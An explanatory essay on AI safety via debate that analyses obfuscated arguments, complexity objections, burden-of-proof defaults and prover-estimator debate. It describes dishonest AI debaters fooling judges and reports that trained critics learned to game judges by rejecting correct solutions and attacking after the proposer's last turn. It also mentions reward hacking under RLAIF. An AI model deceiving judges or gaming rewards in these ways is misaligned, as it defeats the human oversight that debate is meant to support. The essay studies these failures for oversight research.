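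The debate about RSA-2048 is the clearest test, because one side is known to be right. In the opening statements, the dishonest argument is shorter and more familiar because it needs only school arithmetic, while the honest one relies on a proof that most people would find hard to follow. Both arguments are fragile, since one false step would defeat either.

The two arguments differ in how hard a mistake would be to find. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. In this case the judge probably could, at least with expert help, because the proof behind a primality test isn't very long. Nobody can check every step of the factor search, because it has far too many intervals.

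### Which meaning the rule needs

In an ordinary debate, the judge treats an opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there isn't one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the opponent was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is 50% likely to be flawed, and the opponent finds no flaw. The probability of a flaw falls to about 1% if the opponent would catch a real flaw 99% of the time, but only to 49.5% if it would catch one 2% of the time.

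An argument is inscrutable, and a complexity objection to it is justified, when the opponent's failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence that there is none. None of the other meanings captures this. A judge who went by length would wrongly uphold an objection to the calculation and dismiss one to the puzzle, and a judge who went by unfamiliarity would make the same mistakes with the primality proof and the factor search. Fragility comes closer, because an argument made up of checkable steps can be inscrutable only if it is fragile. A judge can therefore dismiss the objection if such an argument would survive many false steps, but can't uphold it just because the argument is fragile.

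Barnes and Christiano describe a more cautious standard, under which the judge would trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because it is small enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion. A proof of 20 steps passes even if every step is necessary, since the judge can check all 20. An argument with 1,000 necessary steps fails unless the judge can check nearly all of them. The judge can apply this standard by looking at an argument's size and structure, regardless of what the debaters know. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that meet it.

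The standard excludes long, fragile arguments even when the debaters understand them well enough to find any mistake. To accept those arguments, the judge would have to know what mistakes the debaters could find, which it can't tell from the argument. The debaters' claims about their own ability are poor evidence, because a dishonest debater will say whatever helps it win.

The reputation of a field doesn't settle the matter either. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. An honest debater also can't prove its ability by finding a mistake in its own argument, because the argument doesn't contain one.

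## Whether a judge can tell a justified objection from an unjustified one

A judge ruling on a complexity objection has to estimate how likely the objector was to find a flaw if there was one. The judge can't follow the whole argument, and the debaters will give opposite advice. Barnes and Christiano described a class of debates in which they saw no way for the judge to decide.

### The indistinguishability argument

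They compare two debates. In one, the proponent defends a false conclusion with an obfuscated argument, and an honest objector says there must be an error somewhere. In the other, the proponent defends a true conclusion with an honest argument that is long and fragile, and a dishonest objector makes the same objection. The judge can't tell these debates apart if five conditions hold.

1. Both kinds of debate occur.
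2. The debaters behave alike in both. One trusts the argument, and the other says that it probably contains a flaw but can't say where.
3. Spot checks almost always pass. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step of the obfuscated one.
4. The honest proponent can't convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there was one.
5. Obfuscated arguments have no other feature that the judge could recognise.

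If all five hold, the judge has to treat the two objections alike. It must either uphold both and reject an argument for a true conclusion, or dismiss both and accept a false conclusion.

In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes described two classes of hope about obfuscated arguments. One is that they seldom cause trouble in practice, and the other is that some protocol could distinguish the two kinds of debate.

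Obfuscated arguments might seldom cause trouble because they are hard to build for arbitrary claims, in which case honest debaters will rarely need the complexity objection. Barnes thought it plausible that her own method of building them fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. Another possibility is that honest debaters usually have a compact argument that survives small errors. Barnes found exceptions easy to think of, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations, but these may be uncommon. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. If compact honest arguments are common, a judge who upholds the objection too readily will do little harm.

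Honest and dishonest debaters may also behave differently. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models tend to be less convincing when they argue against their own beliefs, so a judge could treat an unconvincing argument as a sign of dishonesty. But the same experiments suggest that arguing against their beliefs can lead models to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. Training would also reward a dishonest debater for hiding any signs of dishonesty.

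Spot checks work even less well in practice, because judges make mistakes. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves, and the judge rejects 99% of false leaves but also 1% of true ones. A random leaf then fails the check 1.0% of the time if the argument is honest, compared with 1.1% if one leaf is false. A judge who starts out undecided and sees one leaf fail should think the argument is only about 52% likely to be flawed.

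Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one. The first is that an obfuscated argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. But an honest debater who relied on intuition or shortcuts also has to construct a different argument for the judge. The second is that an obfuscated argument is long and has many necessary steps, but honest arguments about physics turned out to be like this too. An expert might still sense that something is wrong, but Barnes told a reader of the post that this helps only if the expert can explain the suspicion to the judge.

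The honest proponent could also try to show that its opponent ought to have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano write that this might fail because the opponent really couldn't have found one, because the proponent doesn't know whether it could, or because the proponent knows but can't convey the reason. In the first case, the objection is justified even though the conclusion is true. If the opponent could have found a flaw but the proponent can't show this, the objection is unjustified, but the judge has no grounds to dismiss it.

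### The physics debates

The argument came out of debates between people. Barnes and colleagues took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. They looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably but smart, attentive judges often got wrong, and that had no simple, decisive argument for the right answer. One expert debater honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

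Early debates in free text fell short of this standard, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The researchers then moved to structured rules and worked on one failure at a time. Many of the judges they hired online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, and Barnes and Christiano describe a test to screen them out. It admitted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers wanted careful judges who would still find the debate problems hard.

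One problem asked which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes played both debaters. As the honest one, she believed that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest one, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt farther. She was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but couldn't find the error.

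A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on one very small claim rather than on that preference, because they doubted that judges could weigh two large arguments against each other in fields they didn't understand.

Barnes and Christiano later published argument trees for several of these problems. The dishonest trees concern an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without looking at every claim. The honest trees are hardly easier to judge. The largest disagreement at a leaf was over a claim that one debater gave a probability of about 100% and the other gave 96%.

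The scoring rule explains why such a small gap demands so much confidence from the judge. A debater scores better the closer its stated probability is to the judge's, and the rule punishes overconfidence heavily. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and its opponent says 96%. If the judge's own probability is *p*, the honest debater comes out ahead only if

*p* × ln(0.999/0.96) > (1 − *p*) × ln(0.04/0.001).

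This requires *p* to be above about 98.9%. A judge who is 97% sure of a true claim will therefore favour the dishonest debater. If the opponent says 99% instead of 96%, the judge has to be 99.6% sure.

The honest tree for a problem called "Three bergs" has another weakness. It contains more than 20 claims but reaches a leaf in only one branch. According to the post, the honest debater would probably lose if the judge examined claim 9, because the post's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it. The honest debater would have to restructure that part of the argument. So an honest argument can fail a spot check even when its conclusion is true.

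These debates show that obfuscated arguments can arise between competent people, but Barnes and Christiano don't report how often such arguments would deceive a judge. They also don't report asking judges to sort honest trees from dishonest ones, so the claim that the two are indistinguishable rests on their own examination of examples. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. She added that people may not be naturally good at making obfuscated arguments, and that a machine might do better. The strategy's value was less clear in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater has many easier tricks there.

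### Debating the objection

A reader also suggested in 2020 that an honest debater should respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a debate about whether it is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. It might work for RSA-2048, where the objector can explain why the false interval is hard to find.

Barnes was concerned about objectors who can't give such an explanation. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach to a new problem will get messy and that another is cleaner. The feeling may be reliable, but the physicist can't break it down into steps for a judge to check. Barnes thought debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

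An honest objector may have sound doubts that it can't put into words. A dishonest objector can claim to have the same kind of doubts about a true argument, and the judge can't inspect the doubts in either case. The outcome then depends on which debater has the burden of proof. If the objector has to prove that the argument is uncheckable, an honest objector who can't explain its doubts loses and the false conclusion stands. If the proponent has to prove that the argument is checkable, a dishonest objector can challenge every long argument without providing any evidence.

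The debate about the objection can itself become obfuscated. A dishonest objector could support its claim with hundreds of small steps about what the debaters can and can't compute. The honest proponent might know that one of these steps was false but not which one, and would then have to make a complexity objection of its own. The rules could prevent this by requiring the case for an objection to be short enough for the judge to check in full. Some justified objections would then fail because nobody could state their grounds briefly.

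### Asking whether the debaters would have found a flaw

The second hope Barnes described in 2025 is that a protocol could instead establish what the debaters are able to find. In some debates, the argument follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding, so they could easily say which branch contained a flaw if there was one. The proof behind a primality test is an example, because mathematical concepts let the debaters quickly see whether a proposed lemma is correct. In other debates, they could not easily locate a flaw. For example, they have no comparable way to tell which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048.

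A protocol that could recognise this difference would let judges trust some arguments that are large and fragile. Barnes did not expect it to work for everything a model has learned, because some of that may have no supporting argument that humans can understand. She described such a protocol as a hope and did not propose a way to build one.

The judge could plant an error in a copy of the argument and see whether the debaters find it. But a dishonest objector could easily pretend not to find the error, which would make a true argument look uncheckable. The judge could instead test a fresh copy of the honest proponent, but the judge doesn't know which debater is honest, and a dishonest proponent also has a strong incentive to find the error.

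Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who can count exactly in small ranges but can only estimate in larger ones. These debaters would catch every error planted in a small range, but in a large range they could miss an error smaller than the uncertainty in their estimates. A good result on the small ranges would wrongly suggest that their silence about the large ones was strong evidence that there were no errors.

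The opponent also has to know what the proponent knows. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said this condition fails if the proponent is a stronger or very different model, which may be able to handle arguments that its opponent can't. A judge who relied on the opponent's general record would then underestimate the risk.

### Making the proponent show that the argument can be checked

The burden could also lie with the proponent from the start. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews in which a person checks a single language model's claim by repeatedly asking for details and checking them. The claim passes once the checks have produced enough evidence, and fails if any check fails. It also fails if the permitted rounds run out first, so nobody has to object.

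The guarantee against false claims requires each check to have a known minimum chance of exposing one, however the model answers. If that chance is 20%, 14 checks are enough to keep the probability of accepting a false claim below 5%, but if it is 5%, 59 are needed. A long argument with a single hidden error would need an impractical number of checks.

More checks also make a true claim more likely to fail one, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If a true claim has a 99% chance of passing each check, it has an 87% chance of passing 14 checks but only a 55% chance of passing 59. People may be less reliable than that. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was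 unreliable.

A dishonest objector could exploit these mistakes if it could choose which claims to check. In the "Three bergs" argument, for example, it would choose claim 9. It could also keep asking for details until the rounds ran out. Random checks prevent both tactics, but they also stop an honest objector from going straight to a flaw it knows about. A debate could let objectors choose the step to check when they allege that a particular step is false, and use random checks when they allege only that the argument is uncheckable. Li and colleagues' protocol instead settles its version of the objection by calculation.

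### How judges have coped in experiments

Some debates between people have gone much better than the physics debates. In the reading experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could question the debaters and see quotations from the story. Judges in the physics debates could do neither, and the questions were harder because they were chosen to find the limits of the method. Only 4% of the wrong verdicts in the reading experiment came from debates that even an attentive judge would have found hard to follow, while 46% came from debates in which the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

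The result doesn't rule out obfuscation. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies, and that some questions might lead to arguments too complex for a judge to understand. Letting judges report low confidence is only a partial safeguard, because judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. A judge may therefore not notice that it doesn't understand an argument well enough to rule on it.

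Style can also influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories. In most debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches by adding jargon, length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early information. The altered side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. The researchers could not establish the effect of any single technique, and they had kept only altered debates that moved at least one AI judge. A complexity objection would probably make judges more susceptible to such effects, since it gives them less to check.

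Letting judges do their own research may not solve the problem. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after looking for information online, even when the answers were wrong.

Experiments with AI judges suggest that criticism helps most when the judge can verify it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose answers to programming and logic problems and another, the critic, say whether it agreed. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said, such as a claim that a program failed on a particular input. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and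 the judge checked less once the critic had spoken, treating its disagreement as testimony.

A debater who says only that an argument is too complex does not give the judge an input on which the argument fails. The judge can examine only the argument's structure or the debaters' abilities, and otherwise has to take the objector's word. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before anyone relies on debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. A developer could run the same checks for complexity objections, but would need arguments for which someone already knew whether the objection was justified.

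Allowing debaters to concede may help with other disagreements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary debate with a procedure in which two models look for the point their disagreement depends on and may adopt each other's answers. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with debate. The paper assumes that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. A dishonest debater need not concede, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater can identify the point that matters.

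The clearest warning about unjustified objections comes from *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a July 2026 research update on models trained to debate competition mathematics. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a judge, in some runs a weaker model, decided whether to accept it. The critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was correct.

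The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". When it had two turns, it learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it once the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same thing happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

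These critics did not say that the solutions were uncheckable, but they won by dismissing a whole argument, as a dishonest debater would with a complexity objection. The update suggests having both sides make their final statements at the same time, which would remove the advantage of speaking last, and penalising a critic if the proposer can show that its criticism is spurious. The penalty would work only if the judge could recognise a spurious criticism, which is already the difficulty with complexity objections.

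The proposed solutions nevertheless became more accurate during training. Even when the judge was likely to reject a solution, the proposer apparently did better by offering the best one it could. An imperfect judge may therefore be good enough to improve a model's answers even if it is too unreliable to settle individual disputes. This result comes from a single set of runs on problems with clear answers, and the researchers cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

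Other training experiments also found benefits. The Google DeepMind post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares debate training on mathematics with training a single model directly on an AI judge's scores. With direct training, the scores kept rising after the answers had started to get worse. Debate reduced this problem. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, which covers programming, logic and formal proofs, extra rounds of debate made judges harder to exploit in the settings where exploitation occurred. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference.

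No published experiment appears to have let debaters make complexity objections and measured how often judges upheld justified and unjustified ones. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which a debater expresses doubt through probabilities. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team hoped to build datasets designed to reveal them. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a standard of very high reliability rather than a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. A direct test of the complexity objection would also need honest and obfuscated arguments of similar size, and judges who didn't know which was which.

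## What the judge should conclude when the objection succeeds

Suppose the judge upholds a complexity objection. It could then draw three different conclusions:

- The argument fails, so the judge stops counting it as support for its answer.
- The debater who made the argument loses, so training penalises that debater.
- The opposite answer is true.

A successful objection shows only that the argument fails, though in a debate between "yes" and "no" it can seem to show more. The debaters would probably have missed any flaw in the argument, so their failure to find one is very little evidence that it is sound. The judge should therefore stop counting the argument in favor of its answer, without treating the objection as evidence that the answer is wrong.

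Criminal courts make the same distinction. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, a philosophy paper about when one side should have more to prove, points out that a jury with reasonable doubt must find the accused not guilty, whether or not there is evidence of innocence. The paper also imagines a man who needs to use a ladder but has no good evidence that it is safe. He should stay off it, but he doesn't have to believe that it is unsafe. If an insurer lets him climb only ladders that have passed a particular test, he must stay off an untested ladder even if he believes it is safe. A judge can likewise reject an argument while thinking that its conclusion is probably true.

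### Why the opposite answer doesn't follow

In the RSA-2048 debate, the judge may reject the dishonest debater's search through the intervals because nobody can check it, but rejecting it doesn't show that the number has smaller factors. The honest debater's primality test is the evidence for that, and without it the judge would have no grounds for either answer.

Treating a failed argument as proof of the opposite answer can also lead to a contradiction. If the judge upholds objections to both debaters' arguments, it would have to conclude that the answer is both "no" and "yes". When a question has more than two possible answers, it isn't clear which one the judge should adopt. In the holiday debate described by Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but even if she is right, Hawaii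 might be better than Alaska.

The lack of a checkable argument can still be some evidence against an answer. Suppose the judge starts by thinking "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the debater defending "yes" has only an uncheckable argument. Suppose also that true "yes" answers have a checkable argument 70% of the time, that false ones never do, and that debaters use such an argument whenever it exists. The probability of "yes" then falls from 50% to 23%. If only 10% of true "yes" answers have a checkable argument, it falls only to 47%.

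The judge must apply the same reasoning to the other side. If true "no" answers have checkable arguments just as often, and the debater defending "no" doesn't produce one either, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the probability returns to 50%.

### What each default rewards

A judge can rule against a debater without deciding the question. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish a debater whose opponent exposes it as misleading, even if the debate never answers the original question. But their game is zero-sum, so if the two debaters defend opposite answers, penalising one debater reinforces the other's answer, whatever the judge believes. The default verdict therefore affects what the model learns.

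The simplest default is that the objector wins. But when the true answer needs a long argument, this lets a debater win by stating the false answer, offering no support for it, and objecting to the opponent's argument. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids this problem because the attacking debater has no answer of its own to defend.

The judge could also default to a fixed answer. For example, a developer might decide in advance that if the argument for deploying a system fails, the answer is "do not deploy". This encourages the debater who favours deployment to look for an argument that the judge can check. If there isn't one, that debater will keep losing and will eventually learn to say "do not deploy" too.

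*RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* describes the hope that debaters who can choose their position will find it easier to win with a true one. But if the judge has a fixed default answer, that answer is easier to win with whenever the truth needs a long argument. Both debaters may then give the default answer, as the 2018 rules allow, and neither will have anything to object to. The developer will see the two models agree and may not realise that the default is the reason.

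The judge could also give no verdict, so that neither debater gains or loses. Irving and colleagues write that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous". Giving no verdict at least avoids rewarding a false answer. Its main weakness is that a dishonest debater can avoid losing by forcing a draw.

Giving no verdict during training also doesn't teach the model to stay silent afterwards. When it later answers questions without debating, it will still answer the ones that always ended in a draw, although training gave it no reason to answer them truthfully. A developer who wants the model to say it can't establish the answer has to reward it for saying so, as in the 2018 proposal about admitting ignorance. A debater who knows its own argument is uncheckable likewise needs a reward for admitting it. In a comment on *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*,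 Ethan Elasky pointed out that letting debaters concede makes little sense in such training unless they get some reward for it.

The size of the penalty also affects whether a debater does better by lying. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A debater knows that the true answer needs an uncheckable argument, but that a short, misleading argument for a false answer would fool the judge 5% of the time. Lying scores −0.9 on average, so it is the better strategy if an uncheckable argument counts as a loss, which scores −1. If an uncheckable argument counts as a draw, honesty scores 0, and lying is better only if it works more than half the time.

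The judge could also choose an outcome between a draw and a loss for the proponent. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give one debater any score between −1 and 1 and the other debater the opposite score. They wanted to discourage debaters who are behind from gambling, as they have reason to do when only winning counts. A groundless complexity objection is one such gamble. If a successful objection gave the proponent −0.2 and the objector 0.2, the objector would have less to gain from it, and an honest proponent would be tempted to lie only if the lie worked more than 40% of the time.

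### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a judge hears debates on 100 yes-or-no questions. In 60, the true answer has an argument that the judge can check, and the judge rules correctly. In the other 40, the true answer needs an argument too long to check. In these 40 debates, the honest debater presents its argument, the dishonest one objects, and the judge upholds the objection. The true answer is "no" in 25 of them and "yes" in 15.

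| Default | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Questions with no answer rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" stands | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| "Yes" stands | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| No verdict | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Proponent loses, and the objector defends no answer | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Objector's answer wins | 60 | 40 | 0 |

If the judge always answers "no" when the objection succeeds, it makes 15 errors, all on questions whose true answer is "yes". If it gives no verdict, it leaves 40 questions unanswered. If the proponent simply loses, 40 true answers go unrewarded. The judge endorses the same answers under these last two rules, but the honest debater scores 0 under the first and −1 under the second, which can make lying worthwhile. Letting the objector's answer win is the worst default, because training then rewards 40 false answers.

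The fixed "no" gets the most right answers, but that count is misleading. The judge gets 25 of the 40 hard questions right only because their true answers happen to be "no", and it could have done the same without listening to the debates.

The overall accuracy of 85% also hides how one-sided the errors are. If the 60 easier questions are split evenly between "yes" and "no", the judge is right on all 55 questions whose true answer is "no" but on only 30 of the 45 (67%) whose true answer is "yes". Elasky and colleagues describe a similar problem in a 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* Judges who hear from only one side can become more likely to agree with it, and raw accuracy can hide the direction of the resulting mistakes. The post therefore reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect verdicts.

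Unjustified objections make the imbalance worse. If the judge also upholds objections to 10 of the 30 checkable arguments for "yes", a fixed "no" produces 25 errors, all in the same direction.

### When both debaters object

So far, only the dishonest debater has objected. But it can also support its false answer with an obfuscated argument, and the honest debater will then object too. In the RSA-2048 debate from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater may be able to show that its own proof is easier to check. If both answers depend on long, fragile arguments, neither debater can show that its argument is easier to check than the other's.

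When both debaters' objections are justified, both arguments fail and the judge has no reason to prefer either answer. The judge can't declare the objector the winner, because both objected. If the win goes to whoever objected first, the result depends on who speaks first.

Irving and colleagues suggest three ways to remove an advantage that comes from speaking order, but none of them helps here. If the debaters make their statements at the same time, they both object at the same time. If they debate twice, with each going first once, each wins once. If the disadvantaged side gets extra points, as the second player does in Go, whichever side receives the points wins. A coin toss would pick a winner, but over the 40 hard questions it would reward about 20 false answers.

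The complexity objection can therefore decide this case only if the rules already include a default or give one side the burden of proof. The judge shouldn't choose a default after hearing the arguments, because the debaters would compete to influence that choice, and the judge would have no better basis for it than for choosing an answer.

A debate protocol can place the burden of proof on one answer in advance, so that "no" stands unless someone establishes "yes". It can instead place the burden on one debater's role. In Li and colleagues' protocol, one debater chooses "yes" or "no" and must support that choice. This treats both answers alike, but if neither has an acceptable argument, that debater loses whichever it chooses and the question stays open.

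Giving the debaters different burdens makes the protocol more complicated. One commenter on *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety* warned that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken the benefit of training a model against itself, so they need a good justification. The post describes how American policy debate compensates the side with the burden of proof by letting it speak last. An AI debate could do the same, provided the final speech contained no new arguments.

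### When an uneven burden is justified

*Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) uses a standard definition of a burden of proof with three parts: who has the burden, what they have to support, and how strong the support must be. A rule for complexity objections has to specify all three. A rule that only places the burden on the debater who favours deployment, for example, does not specify how easy that debater's argument must be to check.

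Godden and Wells also describe a model of discussion in which someone who merely expresses doubt, for example by asking "why?", has no burden of proof. A complexity objection goes further, because the objector claims that the argument can't be checked. The objector should have to support that claim, but doesn't have to prove the opposite answer.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* distinguishes the evidence people need to hold a view from the evidence they need to present in a discussion. The paper argues that one side should need stronger evidence than the other only when the question matters for some decision and a mistake in one direction would be worse. Whether a ladder is safe is such a question, because climbing an unsafe one could be fatal, while staying off a safe one only leaves the gutters dirty. By contrast, someone who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork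 in the road loses about as much by wrongly going left as by wrongly going right, so the evidence for each direction should have to meet the same standard.

Even when people only want to know the truth, they may save effort by asking one side for more of the evidence. Tax authorities ask taxpayers for evidence of their income because taxpayers can easily provide it. The same reasoning applies to claims that nobody can refute. Someone who believes that the Crimean War was faked can say that all the historical documents are fakes too, so it is more productive to ask for evidence of the claim than to try to disprove it.

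An obfuscated argument is similarly hard to refute, which is a good reason to make the proponent provide something the judge can check. The comparison with taxpayers is weaker, because the debaters are usually copies of the same model and the proponent has no special access to the evidence. But the proponent chooses which argument to make, and can look for a simpler one before the debate starts.

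These considerations can justify throwing out an uncheckable argument, but not adopting a fixed answer. If the question is who wrote an anonymous medieval poem and nothing depends on the answer, the judge can say it doesn't know. A fixed default makes more sense when somebody has to act and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to deploy a system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, based on whatever evidence remains after the judge has thrown out the uncheckable arguments. Let *D* be the cost of deploying an unsafe system and *R* the cost of refusing to deploy a safe one. Deploying has the lower expected cost if

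(1 − *p*) × *D* < *p* × *R*,

which means that *p* must be greater than *D*/(*D* + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally costly, the developer should deploy when the system is more than 50% likely to be safe. If deploying an unsafe system is nine times as costly, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as costly, the threshold is 99%.

In the example with 100 questions, suppose "yes" means that a system is safe to deploy. A fixed "no" then wrongly blocks 15 safe systems, while a fixed "yes" wrongly allows 25 unsafe ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, "no" is the better default simply because more of the hard questions have that answer. If wrongly allowing a system is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking one, the weighted totals are 15 for "no" and 250 for "yes".

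Refusing to act is sometimes the more harmful mistake. Suppose the systems are urgent software patches for security holes that attackers are already exploiting, and wrongly withholding a patch does ten times as much harm as wrongly releasing one. Always answering "no" then causes 150 units of harm, and always answering "yes" causes 25.

The default answer should depend on its consequences, not on how the question is worded. If the aim is to avoid deploying a dangerous system, the default should be "no" for "Is this system safe to deploy?" and "yes" for "Is this system dangerous to deploy?" A developer who used "no" as the default for every question would treat a system as harmless whenever the argument that it was dangerous was too long to check.

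One kind of error can also do more harm than the other during training. If a developer's safety case depends on debate training, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch, rewarding false answers would undermine the safety case, while failing to reward some true ones would mainly make the system less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly say that their protocol "errs on the side of safety" by rejecting arguments whose truth it can't determine.

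The developer's decision and the debaters' reward can have different defaults. After a successful complexity objection, a developer can decline to deploy a system and still score the debate as a draw. This avoids the worse mistake, deploying an unsafe system, without teaching the model that "unsafe" was the true answer.

A failed argument for deployment may also support something less risky. Godden and Wells argue that a person who recommends an action has to show that others should take it, while a person who only proposes it for consideration has to show that the action is possible. A long argument that a system is safe might therefore fail as a reason to deploy it but still justify considering a small, reversible trial.

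## Prover-estimator debate: doubting an argument without naming the false step

A judge who hears a complexity objection has to decide whether it is justified and, if so, what follows. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids both decisions. The objector expresses its doubts by assigning each sub-claim a probability, and the proponent has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the false step, the proponent can't do this reliably and gets almost no reward.

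### Who has to find the error

In this protocol the proponent, not the objector, chooses which sub-claim to examine. The paper calls the proponent the prover, or Alice, and the objector the estimator, or Bob. Bob only has to give reasonable estimates of how likely each sub-claim is.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. The reviewer had to guess where a bug was under the old rules, but now gives each part of the code a modest probability of being right. The programmer then has to find a part where that doubt is unreasonable, and can do so if they have tested the code well.

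Bob therefore never has to prove that the argument is uncheckable, and the judge never has to estimate what the debaters could have found. But if Bob gives a true claim a low probability, Alice can point to it, and the debate continues from that claim until the judge checks a leaf. A critic who condemned everything, as the critics in the competition-mathematics experiment learned to do, would lose to an honest Alice with a suitable argument.

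### The rewards in numbers

Suppose the claim is that an online service will stay up tonight. The service runs on eight servers and can survive the failure of one but not two. Alice splits the claim into eight sub-claims, each stating that a different server works. All eight servers do work, so the claim is true.

The rewards depend on a number, ρ, that limits how much errors can grow from the sub-claims to the claim. Here ρ is 4, so if Bob's probability for every server is off by at most 1 percentage point, his probability for the service can be off by at most 4 points. It is off by the full 4 points if he says that servers only fail in pairs. A higher ρ means a more fragile argument. ρ equals what complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity.

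With one split, the debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets 1/16 if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. It can depend on whether the earlier sub-claims are true.
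4. A second draw uses these probabilities to decide which servers work, and so whether the service stays up. The result is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If Alice said "too low", she gets a quarter of the difference between the result and Bob's first probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing.
5. Alice picks a server and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. The judge checks the server, and Alice gets the full difference between the truth and Bob's probability, with the sign set in the same way.

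Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In a longer debate, Alice splits the sub-claim she picked, and steps 2 to 4 repeat before the judge checks a leaf. Each reward is ρ times the previous one, and the first is 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* splits.

The table shows Alice's average payments when she is honest. In the last two rows, Bob lies about the service, claiming it has only a 40% chance of staying up.

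| Bob's probability for the service | For each server | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 40% | 85% | 0.025 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.175 |

In the second row, Bob lies about the service but tells the truth about the servers. The service then stays up in every draw, which contradicts his 40% estimate, and Alice collects a quarter of the 60-point gap. In the third row, he makes his estimates consistent by saying there is a 60% chance that two servers are down. This implies that each server has a 15% chance of being down, so Alice picks any server, and the judge finds that it works.

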